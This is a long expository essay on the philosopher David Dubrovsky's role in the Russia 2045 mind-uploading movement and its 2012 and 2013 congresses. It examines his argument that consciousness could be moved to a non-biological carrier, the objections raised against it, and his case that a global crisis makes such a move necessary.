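# David Dubrovsky's role in the Russia 2045 Initiative and the Global Future 2045 congresses

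## The Russia 2045 movement and Dubrovsky's place in it

Russia 2045 is a Russian public movement that the entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded in February 2011. It aims to extend life without limit by moving human personality from the biological body into an artificial one. Abroad it is known as the 2045 Initiative. It organised two international congresses called Global Future 2045 (GF2045), in Moscow in February 2012 and in New York in June 2013. David Dubrovsky, a Russian philosopher of consciousness, was one of the movement's leading advocates among Russian academics. He spoke at both congresses, edited a book for the movement and argued for its programme in print.

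Dubrovsky was in his eighties by then. He had served at the front as a teenager in the Second World War, studied philosophy in Kiev and taught at a medical institute in Donetsk, where he came to know many neurophysiologists. His central subject is how conscious experience relates to processes in the brain. *Consciousness and the Brain* (Dubrovsky, 2024) dates his approach to it from the early 1960s. In Pirozhkova's *Philosophy and Karate-do. The Path to Oneself*, an interview for his 85th birthday in 2014, he said that he had joined the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences in 1988 and had then set up the Academy's Scientific Council on the Methodology of Artificial Intelligence with two colleagues. The council drew on twelve academic institutes and held seminars almost every month, where the speakers included neuroscientists and roboticists. At the time of both congresses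 he was a chief research fellow of the Institute and co-chair of the council. *To David Izrailevich Dubrovsky* (2024), a tribute in *Philosophical Sciences*, lists him as the council's deputy chair and the journal's editor-in-chief.

### The founding and the Avatar project

Itskov founded the movement in the year he turned thirty-one. He had earlier set up the web publisher New Media Stars and worked on publicity campaigns for United Russia, the governing party. *The Second International Congress "Global Future 2045"* (Koene and Tuchina, 2013) reports that Russian specialists in neural interfaces, robotics and artificial organs took part in the founding. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist, was the movement's scientific director when he co-wrote that review, so it is an insider's account.

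The counts of supporters also come from the movement itself. Tuchina (2012), in *The International Congress "Global Future 2045"*, gives more than 15,000. Dubrovsky (2013), in *Human Nature, Mass Consciousness and the Global Future*, gives more than 25,000, and a few months later Koene and Tuchina give more than 30,000 worldwide. None of them explains what a person had to do to count as a supporter. It could mean leaving a name on a website rather than giving money or laboratory time, so the figures are best read as a rough measure of interest, which by the movement's count doubled in about fifteen months.

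The Avatar project was the movement's engineering plan. Timur Shchukin, a psychologist who coordinated the movement, told the Moscow congress that the project's first stage was the most fully worked out: a robot that looks exactly like a human being, has greater physical abilities and takes commands from an operator's brain. He divided the work into building the robot, building the interface and preparing the operator, because controlling such a complex machine directly from the brain is difficult. Tuchina describes all four stages without dates; the dates below come from the movement's published roadmap.

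| Stage | What the movement meant to deliver | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar A | A humanlike robot that a person steers through a brain–computer interface | 2015–2020 |
| Avatar B | An artificial body with a life-support system for a living human brain | 2020–2025 |
| Avatar C | A computer model of the brain and an artificial carrier for a person's consciousness | 2030–2035 |
| Avatar D | A body resembling a hologram | 2045 |

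Stage B keeps a person's own brain alive inside a machine, so unlike stage C, it doesn't require an explanation of how a mind could leave its brain. Alexander Kaplan, a Moscow biologist who founded Russia's first laboratory for neural interfaces, argued for stage B in Moscow. He said that nerve cells mostly die because the organs that sustain them fail, and that with better support they might last 200 or 300 years. He also said that an artificial device could already replace any human organ, but no permanent artificial liver existed then. A healthy blood supply also doesn't cure Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease, which Ed Boyden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in New York as losses of information within the brain.

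In stage C, the original brain is gone and the person is supposed to continue in another material. Dubrovsky had worked for decades on whether this is possible even in principle, which is a philosophical question before it is an engineering one.

Dubrovsky placed the plan within what he called NBICS convergence, the merging of nano-, bio-, information, cognitive and social technologies and the sciences behind them. He expected it to produce objects that combine mental, biological and physical components, and self-organising systems in non-biological materials. He also wanted the social and human sciences to lead it, because someone would have to settle the ethical and legal questions, decide which innovations to permit and guard against the risks. This is a large claim for disciplines like his own, and it helps explain why a philosopher would see a place for himself in an engineering programme.

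The final goal was cybernetic immortality, the unlimited continuation of a person in a non-biological system. The phrase comes from the *Cybernetic Manifesto* of Valentin Turchin and Cliff Joslyn. They held that religions owed much of their strength to the promise of an afterlife, that critical scientific thinking had made this promise seem less and less real, and that science could now take up the cause of immortality. Dubrovsky wrote in *Cybernetic Immortality. Fantasy or Scientific Problem?* that Russia 2045 was taking up this cause. In the opening lines, he called cybernetic immortality a scientific problem of roughly the same kind as human spaceflight was when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky posed it at the turn of the twentieth century.

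The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the project. Tsiolkovsky had an equation relating a rocket's final speed to its fuel and exhaust, so engineers knew what they lacked. Nobody has such an equation for a conscious mind. Dubrovsky largely concedes this when he calls reproducing conscious experience in a non-biological carrier the hardest point of the whole problem.

### What Dubrovsky did and what others did

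Dubrovsky counted himself a member of the movement, writing of "we, the active representatives" of Russia 2045. He also edited *Global Future 2045. Convergent Technologies (NBICS) and Transhumanist Evolution*, a 272-page book that the movement's Scientific Council published.

Dubrovsky's exact office in the movement is unclear. Its Scientific Council was responsible for working out how to reach the movement's goals. Dubrovsky says that the council included leading Russian scientists and philosophers, but he names neither its chair nor its members, and the two congress reviews are no more specific. He edited the council's book, so he very probably sat on it, but whether he chaired it is not known. Both reviews introduce him as co-chair of a "Scientific Council", but they mean the Academy's council on artificial intelligence, a separate body that had been at work for about six years when Itskov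 founded Russia 2045.

Other people in the reviews do have titles within the movement or its congresses. Itskov founded the movement and was president of the congresses. Akop Nazaretyan, who ran a centre for "big history" and forecasting at the Academy's Institute of Oriental Studies, co-chaired the Moscow congress, which his centre organised jointly with the movement. Kaplan belonged to the movement's initiative group and, in New York, presented a project to extend the brain's working life several times over with a full prosthetic body. Vitaly Dunin-Barkowski, founder of the Russian neuroinformatics association, led REBRAIN.2045, a project funded by the movement to reverse-engineer the human brain. Koene, who also headed the brain emulation organisation Carbon Copies, was scientific director by 2013.

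Tuchina and, a year later, Koene and Tuchina identify Dubrovsky only by his academic posts. Neither review credits him with a laboratory project, a budget or a part in running the congresses. He contributed arguments, editing and his standing as a senior figure at the Academy, while other people made the movement's technical promises.

### The forecasts and what became of them

Dunin-Barkowski made the most specific of those promises. He told the Moscow congress that his group would spend 2013 analysing experimental data on how the brain works and 2014 describing the principles. It hoped to have an adequate scheme of the brain by the end of 2015. He said that another group, under Alexander Galushkin, would have the hardware ready by then, and that a full-scale working model would probably be assembled no later than 2021.

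Sixteen months later, in New York, the group said it had formulated the main principles of information processing in the cortex and the cerebellum, but it had reduced its goal for 2016 to a basic set of data from which to build a working prototype. There was no accepted scheme of the human brain by the end of 2015, and no working model by the end of 2021. A small budget cannot be the whole reason, since the European Union's Human Brain Project spent about 600 million euros between 2013 and 2023 and also ended without a simulation of a complete human brain.

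Koene's forecast was more modest and careful. He thought a project to analyse and emulate an insect's nervous system might be complete by 2018, based on five years of progress in connectomics, the mapping of connections between nerve cells. By emulation he meant a model that imitates the anatomy and physiology of individual neurons.

The map alone took six years longer than that. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In the same month Philip Shiu and colleagues published a computer model that uses this wiring to predict which neurons respond to the taste of sugar and set off feeding. The model is a success and the nearest thing to what Koene had in mind. But it applies one simple firing rule to every neuron and leaves out the neurons' shapes and much of the brain's chemistry,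 so the emulation is still incomplete by his own standard.

Mammals are much further off. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with recordings of activity from many of the same neurons. The sample holds more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses but is well under one per cent of a mouse's brain. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons.

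The first two Avatar deadlines have also passed. Stage A had some real technology behind it. In New York, José Carmena of the University of California, Berkeley, described an experimental implant that lets a paralysed person move a robotic arm. But no complete humanlike body controlled directly by its owner's brain was in use by 2020, and nobody has kept a human brain alive in an artificial body, which stage B required by 2025.

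George Church, a Harvard geneticist who spoke at the New York congress, told *The New York Times* in June 2013 that many parts of Itskov's plans did not connect and that they were not a real road map. Another speaker, Martine Rothblatt, head of the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, thought the project no wilder than liver and kidney transplants had seemed in the early 1960s. Church's criticism has held up better, because surgeons in the 1960s knew which organ they had to move and roughly what it did, whereas the later Avatar stages depended on an understanding of the brain that did not yet exist.

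Dubrovsky gave few dates. He criticised the engineer Alexander Bolonkin, who in 1998 had promised immortality by 2020, as far too optimistic, but he took seriously IBM's announcement of a supercomputer that would match the brain's information capacity by 2019. He hoped for a breakthrough within ten to fifteen years in understanding how the brain sustains a conscious self. His essay is undated, but it gives the same number of supporters, 15,000, as Tuchina does in 2012. If he wrote it around then, he had about 2022 to 2027 in mind. Neuroscientists have learned a good deal since, but there are still competing theories of consciousness, and none provides a design that engineers could copy.

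### After New York

At the end of the Moscow congress, Itskov announced that GF2045 would be held every year in a different country. New York hosted the second congress on schedule. At the end of the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro's talk there, his robot double announced that it would speak at the next year's congress without a human helper. There was no third international congress, though conferences inside Russia also used the GF2045 name.

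Itskov continued to promote the idea for some years. In August 2013 he brought Nigel Ackland, who wears an advanced prosthetic hand and had won a standing ovation in New York, to Moscow for a press conference on artificial bodies. In a 2016 BBC documentary he still said his ultimate goal was to transfer a personality into an artificial carrier. By late 2017 he was publishing from a non-profit organisation, MIR 2045. In *Sociocultural Aspects of Discussions about a Cybernetic Substratum* (2017), Itskov maintains that critics of Russia 2045 object more out of habit and cultural stereotype than because they doubt the project can work. He answers them with precedents from Russian religious philosophy and Eastern thought. He reports no technical results, two years after the brain scheme was due, and his answer to the cultural objections does not address the engineering ones.

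Dubrovsky returned to his older subject. When Pirozhkova asked him in 2014 what he had worked on at the Institute, he talked at length about his books and the Academy's council but did not mention Russia 2045. In *Philosophy as a Profession, a Career and a Way of Life* (Dubrovsky and Reznik 2020), a conversation from April 2019, he still spoke of a mounting crisis of civilisation and the need to change human consciousness. The help he described came from Buddhist meditation and his meetings with the Dalai Lama in 2017 and 2018.

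Itskov continued to cite Dubrovsky for the passage from Turchin and Joslyn about religion and immortality. For an account of the mind, however, he turned to Shchukin, the movement's coordinator, who describes human subjectivity as largely a virtual product and an "illusory process". Dubrovsky could hardly have accepted that view, since he holds that there is no person to transfer without subjective reality, his term for conscious experience as the person having it knows it.

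## The Moscow congress of 2012 and the argument for moving a mind to another material

The first GF2045 congress met in Moscow from 17 to 20 February 2012. Russia 2045 organised it with Akop Nazaretyan's centre for "big history". Speakers came from Russia, North America, Britain, the Netherlands, Australia and elsewhere. Tuchina counts more than fifty speakers, who covered subjects from spaceflight and quantum technology to the psychology of immortality.

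Sources differ on how many people came to listen. Tuchina gives about 1,500 over three days, Dubrovsky's 2013 article gives about 1,000, and *Life extension for all* (2012), a press item from two days after the close, gives about 500. The figures may count different things, since 500 people attending on each of three days would make 1,500 visits, but this is a guess and does not explain Dubrovsky's figure.

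Tuchina thought the conversation between scientists and religious figures set the congress apart from similar conferences. Swami Vishnudevananda Giri, a yoga master, said that medicine had never cured anyone of death and called for a "medicine of immortality". An Orthodox archbishop from Ottawa spoke about spiritual values. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, also on the programme, predicted that tiny robots would repair the body from inside. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared two routes to a very long life, one biological and one through a detailed computer copy of the brain. He thought the digital route was more likely in the long run, and noted that a digital person could keep backup copies.

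On the last day, the participants considered two documents. Itskov had drafted a resolution on immortality, and Barry Rodrigue, an American scholar who co-chaired the congress, offered a manifesto that called for worldwide regulation of innovation. Rodrigue feared that people who expect technology to save them will feel free to use up the natural world. According to Sociostudies' *On the February 17-20, 2012, International Congress "Global Future 2045"* (2012), participants could sign either document or both. Speaking at the congress therefore did not commit anyone to Itskov's aims.

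Dubrovsky told the congress that humanity could avert a planetary catastrophe only by changing the consciousness of the ordinary person. He said the ideas of Russia 2045 gave hope of forming a collective force strong enough to do it.

### The artificial tooth

Dubrovsky's talk was titled "Consciousness and the Brain: Prospects for Transforming Human Nature". In the passage that Tuchina prints, he describes a dentist replacing a tooth with an artificial one, which has the same function but is made of a different material. He argues that such replacements have no limit in theory, so the information processes behind conscious experience could in principle run on non-biological materials.

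The tooth example works because a dentist can list what a tooth has to do, and anyone can check whether the new one does it. Nobody has such a list for conscious experience, so nobody could check whether a replacement had left something out. The dental patient also survives the procedure and can report any pain.

Koene and Tuchina report that in New York in 2013, Theodore Berger described a chip that takes over the work of a rat's hippocampus, a structure needed for forming memories. Philosophy Now accepts that surgeons may replace hearts, kidneys and legs but describes the challenges of a brain prosthesis as insuperable, which is too strong for parts of the brain. However, Berger's chip serves a brain that is otherwise intact, and Dubrovsky's conclusion requires the replacements to continue until no original brain is left.

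### The argument in four steps

Soon after the congress, in *Biological Roots of the Anthropological Crisis. What Next?*, Dubrovsky promised a further article on whether the movement's goals were achievable. *Cybernetic Immortality. Fantasy or Scientific Problem?* matches that description. According to a footnote by the philosopher M. V. Dolinina, it appeared in the online newspaper *Vzglyad* on 25 October 2012. An English version followed in *H+ Magazine* in January 2013.

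The argument of the essay runs as follows, with the third step made explicit:

1. Materials with different physical properties can realise the same set of functions. This is the isofunctionalism of systems, which Dubrovsky traces to Alan Turing.
2. Physically different carriers can hold the same information, because there is more than one way to encode it.
3. Conscious states are information that the brain carries.
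4. A non-biological system could therefore, in principle, reproduce the functions of a living brain, including its mental functions.

Dubrovsky explains the third step in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* (2019). He treats a person's visual image of an object as information about that object, and a pattern of brain activity as the carrier of that information. The two occur together and neither causes the other. He calls this relation "code dependence", meaning that the pattern is the code in which the image exists. He illustrates the second step with a forecast of rain, which people can pass on in different languages and in speech, writing or Morse code. Similarly, he thinks a different brain pattern could have carried the same image if the organism's history had been different.

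Turing's result is narrower than the first step. He proved in 1936 that one universal machine can carry out any computation that any other machine of its kind can. This covers manipulating symbols but not digestion, since a computer model of a stomach doesn't digest anything. The argument works only if producing an experience is more like calculating than like digesting, and Dubrovsky assumes this in the third step. He calls the premise "an intuitively acceptable agreement" and says that ordinary and scientific experience confirms it. Someone who doubts that a machine could feel anything has no reason to accept it.

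In *Transhumanism on a Possibility of Real Immortality* (2024), Nikolai Gubanov and Larisa Cheremnykh defend the argument and add the premise that some things are not yet known but nothing is unknowable. Scientists can therefore find out how the brain produces experience, and engineers can use that knowledge to build a system that has experience. This premise helps bridge the gap between what is possible in principle and what people could do in practice. However, knowing how something works doesn't guarantee that another material can do the same. Gubanov and Cheremnykh acknowledge this difficulty and suspect that isofunctionalism may not extend to every function, and that mental functions may need proteins and nucleic acids.

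### Bolonkin's chip and the missing person

Dubrovsky criticised Alexander Bolonkin, who also believed that a mind could be moved to another material, more harshly than he criticised the sceptics. Bolonkin predicted that people would become immortal by having all the information in their brain's neurons copied onto a chip. The resulting "electronic man" would need no air or food, could take on any body and could travel through space at the speed of light.

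Dubrovsky doubted that such a copy was feasible, because brain information has many levels and it is unclear what "all the information" would even mean. Even if it were possible, he wrote, a chip holding everything about a person would be like a book holding everything about that person. People could print more copies of the book or transmit its text into space, but none of this would produce a being that thinks, acts and knows that it exists.

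Bolonkin could fairly reply that a program running on a chip does things that a printout of it never does, so the comparison with a book doesn't settle the matter. Dubrovsky's account of codes offers a better objection. In the 2019 article, information is always information for some self-organising system that can use it. Such a system uses some codes directly, as the muscles of the hand use signals from the brain, but must first translate others. A Morse message about rain, for example, needs an operator who understands Morse. To move the mind itself, engineers would have to rebuild the system that uses the codes as well as the codes themselves, and the second step of the argument doesn't explain how.

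In Dubrovsky's view, Bolonkin leaves out subjective reality. Deep sleep, fainting and coma interrupt it, and it always belongs to a particular self with its own history. He thinks it arose with multicellular animals as a fast way to register the surroundings and control the body while using little energy. In the essay, he assigns it to the brain's "Ego-system", a subsystem responsible for the person's traits. The Ego-system has a genetic level and a biographical level, which reflects the person's life. It processes information in a circular way, combining input from the senses, memory and the centres of motivation to produce a felt sensation.

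From this he draws an account of free will. People are aware of their thoughts but not of the brain activity that carries them. If they can direct their thoughts at will, they must also be directing some of that activity, so the Ego-system organises itself. Even if that is right, it explains how a brain might control itself but not why that control should feel like anything. Many machines, such as thermostats, regulate themselves through feedback, and few people think they feel anything.

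Dubrovsky saw two ways to build what was missing. Neuroscientists could decode how the Ego-system organises itself, and engineers could then recreate that organisation in a suitable material. Or researchers could start from a careful description of conscious experience, thinking and complex activity, and model them using artificial intelligence and artificial life, without waiting for the neuroscientists. The result might be simpler and more reliable than a brain. He argued that evolution relies on enormous redundancy. Fish lay millions of eggs for a few survivors, and a brain can lose millions of neurons in a stroke without much change in how it works.

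On the second route, a conscious system designed from scratch would be a new person, a drawback that Dubrovsky doesn't discuss. To continue an existing person, its makers would have to read that person's biographical level out of the old brain and add it to the new system. They would then face the copying problem that Dubrovsky raised against Bolonkin.

### Does the same function bring the same experience?

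Dubrovsky treats the reproduction of subjective reality as the hardest part of the problem. Closer to Truth's criticism that believers in virtual immortality assume, almost as an article of faith, that a sufficiently advanced AI will be conscious therefore doesn't apply to him. He also allows for a structure quite unlike a brain. *David I. Dubrovsky and Merab Mamardashvili* (Yanes-Fernandez, 2019) is therefore slightly inaccurate in describing a "Dubrovskyan avatar" that reproduces mental operations by technically replicating the biological brain.

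The doubt about proteins is more serious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth developed a version of it in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), arguing that consciousness may depend on the processes by which living things keep themselves alive. Dubrovsky could reply with a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond exactly as the originals did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If experience depended on the biological material, it would have to fade or vanish during the replacement while the person sincerely kept reporting that everything was as vivid as before. Chalmers finds that hard to believe. It is a good reply, but it makes the opposite view look strange without refuting it. It also assumes that an artificial part could do everything a neuron does,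 which a critic like Seth need not grant.

Roger Penrose, the British mathematical physicist, has a different objection, based on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any consistent formal system *F* that contains basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence *G(F)* that *F* cannot prove. Penrose holds that a mathematician can still see that *G(F)* is true, so *F* cannot account for the mathematician's understanding. Since *F* could be any such system, he concludes that no computer program captures human understanding. The usual answer is that the mathematician knows only that *G(F)* is true *if F* is consistent. If *F* were the program of the mathematician's own brain, the mathematician might have no way to know that *F* is consistent.

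The physicist Alexander Panov took up Penrose's argument at the New York congress. Koene and Tuchina report that he said ordinary digital computers could never simulate the brain, however powerful, but quantum computers in principle could. Quantum computers don't solve the problem, because an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can compute everything a standard quantum computer can, though much more slowly for some tasks. If Penrose is right, neither kind of computer could simulate the brain, and he looks to physics that no computer could simulate to explain the mind.

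Dubrovsky can accept either view of computers, because the essay refers only to a suitable non-biological material that somebody will find or create. But he preferred this path to rebuilding the human genome partly because it stays with the "relatively controllable" results of digital modelling. If digital models are inadequate, he loses that advantage.

Ken Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation suggested that a person's identity lies in the connections between neurons. Stuart Hameroff, an American anaesthetist who works with Penrose on a quantum theory of consciousness, answered that researchers must look deeper, inside the neurons. He and Penrose place the decisive events in microtubules, tiny protein tubes within cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states this theory requires would break down in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too quickly for thought,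 though Hameroff and his colleagues dispute his assumptions. Isofunctionalism doesn't fix the scale at which functions must match, so Dubrovsky could agree to copy the insides of neurons too. Hameroff's theory would be a problem for him only if the quantum effect never occurred outside living tissue.

Dolinina criticized isofunctionalism itself. In *Who Will Be Resurrected in the Cybernetic Avatar?*, a paper for a conference in memory of the writer Stanisław Lem, she argues that its supporters leave the nature of consciousness out of their discussion. Drawing on the psychologist James Gibson, she describes experience as what happens to a living creature in surroundings that offer it things to do. In her view, an avatar would only imitate sensation and movement, and its user would have no reason to trust the world it showed. She compares the avatar to a radio telescope, which gives access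 to a reality that nobody perceives directly.

Dubrovsky could accept much of Dolinina's argument. He too ties subjective reality to movement and the control of a body, and he says that nobody can make an artificial body just by swapping parts one by one. But he needn't accept that the body must be biological. People with cochlear implants hear through electrodes and, after some practice, mostly trust what they hear. Dolinina makes a good case that a mind needs a body and a world to act in, but a weaker one that the body must be made of living cells.

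### The same person or a copy?

Even a conscious machine with all of someone's memories might be someone else. The cosmonaut Sergei Krichevsky unintentionally gave an example at the Moscow congress. According to Tuchina, he proposed robot doubles that would go into dangerous regions of space before their human partners, stay in contact with them and gradually take on their personalities, including consciousness. If this worked, the robot and the human would remember the same childhood, but the human would have no less reason to fear death.

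Fight Aging!'s *Considering Cybernetic Immortality* (2013), which introduced an extract from Dubrovsky's essay to English readers, makes the same point about copying, that the self dies while a copy survives. In the discussion below it, the site's author accepts gradual replacement of neurons, arguing that it is no worse than what already happens in a living brain. Dubrovsky could answer the objection the same way, since he expected a transitional stage of systems that combine biological and non-biological parts. But that answer would commit him to converting a living brain slowly and rule out building a replacement separately and switching it on.

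Chalmers is more relaxed about copies. Quoted in *Scientific American*, he compares each waking to "the commencement of a new person". If that is good enough for ordinary survival, he says, then so is "reconstructive uploading", in which others rebuild a person from the records left behind. Dubrovsky could use the same comparison, because he also holds that dreamless sleep interrupts subjective reality. But a sleeper wakes as one person with the same brain, while engineers could reconstruct someone twice.

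The psychologist Alexander Poddyakov, in *Do We Copy the Mind?* (2013), argues that a mind can't be stored as a static record. Even a recorded mind would have to keep functioning to remain a mind, so the copy and the original would diverge. This supports Dubrovsky against Bolonkin, since Dubrovsky also denies that a static record is a person. But it makes the identity problem worse, because while Dubrovsky can say that everyone survives changing over time, he can't say that two people who have diverged are both the original.

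Nazaretyan, the congress's other co-chair, published his own doubts in the book that Dubrovsky edited for the movement. In a passage that Gubanov and Cheremnykh quote, he wrote that changing the bodily basis of sensation, memory and emotion would transform a person far more than ageing or injury does. He thought it a little disingenuous to hope that the former personality would survive. He expected a new kind of mind to develop through a symbiosis of protein and electronic carriers.

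Dubrovsky would find it hard to answer him, because Dubrovsky wanted the new body to change people. He expected it to free them from base drives and petty ambitions and give them values that are hard to imagine today. The more complete the change, the less reason there is to say that the person who wanted to live forever is still there. If the change were gradual, as it is between childhood and old age, there would be more reason to say so, but gradualness would not by itself show that the same person remained.

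### The forecast of a breakthrough

The essay dates from October 2012, so the period in which Dubrovsky forecast a breakthrough ends in October 2027. Elkhova (2024) writes in *Eternal Codes* that the Russia 2045 project closed in March 2018 for lack of research funding.

His second route, through artificial intelligence, has gone furthest in reproducing functions. By 2026 AI systems could reason in ordinary language and prove new theorems, which supports isofunctionalism for much of abstract thought. Researchers still have no agreed test for whether such a system experiences anything.

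Neuroscientists have also become much better at decoding the brain. In August 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford University reported on implants in four people with severe paralysis. Their system turned sentences that the participants only imagined saying into text, with an accuracy of up to 74 per cent. This is an example of what Dubrovsky's 2019 article calls the "direct task", finding the information in a known brain signal. Cybernetic immortality needs the "reverse task", in which researchers start from an experience, find its carrier and learn the carrier's structure well enough to reproduce it. Dubrovsky considers this harder because the same information can have different carriers, which is also the principle that is supposed to make a transfer possible.

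Theories of consciousness have advanced less. In April 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two leading ones, with 256 participants and predictions fixed in advance. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and most of the theory's supporters think a machine could do the same. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure, which implies that an ordinary digital computer running a perfect simulation of a brain would not be conscious. The results went against important predictions of both theories, because the consortium did not find the lasting synchrony at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted, or the burst of frontal activity that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared.

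Philosophers also still dispute Dubrovsky's own theory. In April 2026 *The dialectics of the ideal in the concepts of Evald Vasilyevich Ilyenkov* aimed to reconcile it with the view of Ilyenkov, a Soviet philosopher who explained the ideal through social activity instead of the brain. The period covered by Dubrovsky's forecast ends in less than a year, and the two theories in the Cogitate test still imply opposite conclusions about whether isofunctionalism holds for experience.

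## The New York congress of 2013 and the argument from global crisis

Dubrovsky had argued in Moscow that a mind could in principle move to another material. In New York, he argued that humanity would have to make this move, because otherwise its civilisation might not last beyond the middle of the century.

The second GF2045 congress met on 15 and 16 June 2013 in Alice Tully Hall at Lincoln Center. Besides Penrose, Kurzweil and Church, the speakers included James Martin, founder of the Oxford Martin School; Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence; and Peter Diamandis, founder of the X Prize Foundation. Koene and Tuchina count more than 250 journalists and mention coverage by *Forbes*, *MIT Technology Review* and CNN. Robohub's *Global Future 2045 takes a hard look at today* (2013) complained that the press had headlined androids and immortality instead of Itskov's worry that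 science was advancing without regard for a loss of humanity. *Fortune*'s report, Dillow and Krasnove's *This is what the world will look like In 2045* (2013), draws on Martin, Kurzweil, Diamandis and Church and doesn't mention Dubrovsky.

It is unclear how many people attended the New York congress. Koene and Tuchina's review in *Philosophical Sciences* gives more than 1,500 participants over three days and 50 speakers. The attendance figure almost certainly belongs to Moscow, because the New York congress lasted two days and the sentence follows a passage about Moscow, for which Tuchina had given almost the same numbers. The New York hall seats about 1,100. Global Future 2045's *Acknowledgements*, from the New York proceedings, names only 35 speakers. *The world according to Itskov* (Dambrot, 2013) reports that two of them, Ben Goertzel and David Hanson, never gave their joint talk because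 of a scheduling conflict.

Koene's *Review of GF2045-2013 in New York* gives the title of Dubrovsky's talk as "Human Nature, The Anthropological Crises and the Global Future". According to Koene and Tuchina's other review, Dubrovsky told the audience that civilisation was in *Zeitnot*, a chess term for running out of time, and that only decisive action could prevent an "anthropological catastrophe". The organisers' preliminary programme, which The Kurzweil Library's *Global Future 2045* (2013) reproduces, similarly called for a spiritual and a technological revolution as the only way out of existing crises.

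Martin was just as alarmed, and warned of "gigafamine", the death of more than a billion people from food shortages by mid-century. But many of the remedies Dambrot lists from Martin's talk are conventional, such as cheaper solar power, storing floodwater and a comfortable way of life that does no ecological harm. Koene, by contrast, concluded from Dubrovsky's talk that half-hearted attempts at sustainable development fail to address the root of the problem.

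### From consumption to a new kind of body

Dubrovsky set out the full argument in two articles. *Biological Roots of the Anthropological Crisis* followed the Moscow congress. *Human Nature, Mass Consciousness and the Global Future* developed from a paper for a conference in Belgorod in April 2013, and the reviews of his New York talk repeat some of its wording.

The earlier article starts from what Dubrovsky calls a fundamental asymmetry. Living things direct nearly all their activity outward, towards food, safety and mates. An animal's needs are stable, so this does no harm. In humans, genetic changes removed the limit on needs but left the outward drive in place. People therefore exert enormous power over their surroundings but make hardly any effort to understand or change themselves. Dubrovsky finds this pattern in every people and period and concludes that it must be genetic. The result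 is a "paranoid circle" of producing more to consume more. He compares society to a cancer, which takes matter and energy from its host until both die.

In the later article, he adds aggression and excessive egoism to consumption. He argues that human nature has hardly changed in recorded history. Readers still recognise the types in Theophrastus's *Characters*, written 2,300 years ago, and Pliny the Younger's complaints about greed in Rome could describe the present. In his view, human nature has always obstructed plans to improve society. His main example is Soviet communism, which he thinks failed because ordinary people had too little altruism, and neither force nor "communist upbringing" could give them more.

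As evidence of urgency, he says that humanity uses in nine months what the Earth produces in twelve. The figure resembles the Global Footprint Network's "overshoot" estimates. In 2013 the environmental researcher Linus Blomqvist and colleagues argued that the whole excess in those estimates comes from carbon dioxide emissions, which the network converts into the area of forest needed to absorb them. If they are right, cleaner energy could close this gap without any change in human greed, though it would not stop overfishing or the loss of species.

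Dubrovsky sees two possible ways out. Humanity could rebuild its genome to change its needs and behaviour, or it could embody mind and personality in a self-organising non-biological system. He fears that the genetic route would set off an uncontrollable chain of mutations and produce creatures that leave no room for people.

At least two speakers in New York described options between these two. Martin suggested an extra, synthetic chromosome whose changes a person's children would not inherit, which would remove much of the danger Dubrovsky feared. Church hoped for treatments for behavioural disorders that would leave the genome alone. Neither had a cure for selfishness, and editing it out would be extremely difficult because behavioural traits depend on so many genes. But Dubrovsky had no working alternative either, so he had little reason to narrow the choice to two.

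### Seven reasons and a "neo-humanity"

Dubrovsky gives seven reasons for preferring the non-biological route, three of which concern feasibility. He argues that it avoids radical changes to the genome and relies instead on digital modelling, whose results are easier to control. It can also build on computer science, cybernetics and robotics, and it follows the direction NBICS convergence is already taking.

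Dubrovsky also argues that radically longer lives, and eventually cybernetic immortality, would give people purposes that extend beyond a natural lifespan. He regards the loss of real purpose as the core of the anthropological crisis, so he values such purposes more than longer life itself.

Two of his reasons are environmental. People in artificial bodies could consume information instead of matter and energy, and the project is compatible with protecting life on Earth. In the earlier article he wrote only that the project "does not hinder" such protection, but about a year later he wrote that it helps, without explaining the change. The claim about consumption is doubtful. An adult's body runs on roughly 100 watts, while the average American uses around 9,000 watts from all sources. Some of that goes into growing food and heating homes, and people in artificial bodies might not need food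 or heating. But much of the rest goes into travel, manufacturing and comfort, and the new bodies and their computers would need electricity and metals.

The last reason is that an asteroid, or in the later version a war, could destroy biological life and human reason with it, whereas non-biological minds could spread into space. This is a good reason to have minds in more than one place, but it doesn't support building machines that stay on Earth and depend on the same power stations as everyone else.

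He also applies his main worry unevenly, since immortal machines with greater abilities might push ordinary people aside just as altered humans might. He replies that these successors would still be a kind of humanity. He calls them "neo-humanity" and rejects the word "posthumanity" because he expects them to keep and develop goodness, beauty, truth, justice, love, freedom and creativity. He doubts that the future must belong to a machine civilisation that has broken with these values. He also expects a "planetary consciousness" to form through information networks without abolishing individual minds.

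Yet he says the successors would have purposes that people today find hard or impossible to imagine. The name is therefore more of a hope than a prediction, because nobody can be confident that beings with such purposes will still mean by "justice" what people mean by it now.

### The mid-century turning point

Dubrovsky takes the date of the crisis from other people's work. He refers to numerous studies and mathematical models and cites Nazaretyan, who also presented such calculations in New York. The best known of these calculations is the Snooks–Panov curve, which Panov and the Australian scholar Graeme Snooks found independently. They put the major transitions in the history of life and civilisation in order and found that each phase was about a third as long as the one before.

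If a phase lasts *L* years, that phase and all later ones together last

*L* + *L*/3 + *L*/9 + *L*/27 + … = *L* / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5*L*.

So an infinite number of phases fits into a finite time. After a phase of 90 years, the next ones would last 30 years, 10 years, and three years and four months. The whole series would add up to 135 years, with the first three phases taking 130 and all the others only five. Society can't go through a revolution every month and then every hour, so the pattern has to break, as Panov himself concluded in Moscow. He expected crises to pile up near the end of the series, and thought that humanity, if it survived, would need many mechanisms to keep them in check.

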